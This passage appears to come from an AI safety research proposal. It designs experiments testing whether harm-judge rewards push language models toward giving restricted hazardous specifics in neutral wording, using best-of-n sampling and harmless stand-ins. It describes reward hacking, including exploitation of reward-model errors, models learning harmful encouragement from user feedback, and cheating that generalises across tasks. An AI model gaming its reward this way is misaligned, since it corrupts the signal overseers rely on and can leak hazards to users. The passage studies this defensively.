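Before doing any training, researchers could sample n answers to each question from the starting model and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this needs no extra training, but that a larger n makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. This experiment is meant to find such answers.

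The quillstone numbers show what to expect. The table gives the share of selected answers that contain all the specifics, using the joint reward.

| Number of samples (n) | Surface-cue judge | Content-aware judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 25% | 9% |
| 16 | 56% | Below 0.1% |
| 64 | 96% | Below 0.1% |

With the surface-cue judge, the share falls and then rises as the number of samples grows. Four samples usually include a vague answer or a refusal, which both score higher than a lurid recipe, but seldom include a plain recipe. Sixty-four samples nearly always include a plain recipe, which gets the highest reward. A researcher who tried only four samples might conclude that the judge was making the model safer. With a penalty-only reward, the figures for both judges match the last column.

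The test needs 12,800 answers, 64 for each of 200 topics. If the selected answers don't keep the restricted settings even with this many samples, either the reward favors something else or the model hardly ever gives a full answer in neutral language. Scoring a few handwritten plain recipes would show which, and the researchers could fix the design before training 80 models.

A positive result would show only that the reward favors sanitized hazards among answers the model already gives. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so it can't show whether the model would learn to give those answers during training before it settled on refusing, or whether the behavior would generalize to new topics.

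Best-of-n sampling is also an imperfect guide to how different judges would compare in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relationship between the judge's score and a more reliable score under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning moved further from the starting policy to achieve the same amount of optimization. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, and notes that the importance of accuracy can depend on the training method.

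### Limits of harmless stand-ins

The design's biggest weakness is that language models haven't been trained to be cautious about imaginary glazes. They have been trained extensively on dangerous requests, and that training affects which answers they sample and therefore which ones a reward can reinforce.

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 chat models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. In a therapy-style task, mid-sized chat models learned little or no harmful behavior, but two models of the same size without safety training learned about as much as the smallest chat models. The protection seemed to come from safety training, not size. The models' initial behavior didn't show which of them were protected. Three of the chat models started with no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user, but one of them later became more harmful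 than much smaller models.

Small changes to a task could also alter the result. Larger models became less harmful in the therapy task but more harmful in a similar task where a general chatbot gave advice. When the researchers told the general chatbot that it was a therapist, the link between size and harm disappeared. If changing the role can remove that link, results from glazes may not carry over to dangerous subjects.

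A model that refuses nearly every dangerous request would seldom sample a neutral full answer, so the glaze experiment might exaggerate the risk. It might instead understate the risk, because models learn about real technical subjects largely from neutral prose, and their full answers may start out more neutral than the lurid examples in the experiment. Researchers could reduce the first problem by training the model beforehand to refuse most questions about restricted settings, but this caution would be newer and probably shallower than a commercial model's.

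The judges are also artificial. The experiment would show how a surface-cue judge affects a policy, but not how many developers use one. Finding that out requires testing real judges on matched answers.

Training a model on harmless facts could still make it harmful. Khalifa and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on arithmetic puzzles also cheated on ordinary programming tests. Similarly, a model that learned to give away restricted settings in neutral language might do the same with real hazards it already knew about. The researchers should therefore use a small model with little dangerous knowledge, check its refusals on standard safety tests after training, and keep the trained weights private.

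### Experts and existing models

A second stage would look for the same pattern in real models without training any new ones. A laboratory would compare two saved versions of a model, from just before and just after the training stage that used a harm judge. Under controlled access, experts would count the hazardous specifics in both versions' answers, using a checklist written in advance and without knowing which version produced which answer. Other people would rate the tone, so that no one's impression of the wording affected the count. The laboratory would publish only the totals.

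An intermediate step could be to test both versions of the model on WMDP, a public benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous subjects, which *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses. The benchmark's creators removed operationally sensitive information before releasing it. The results would show whether the training had removed knowledge or left it in place, but not how much of that knowledge the model reveals when someone asks for help.

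The expert comparison would also have a sample size problem. A laboratory may have thousands of answers from each version of the model, but each version's answers usually come from a single training run. The laboratory would need several comparable runs to estimate how often the same training leads to the same result.
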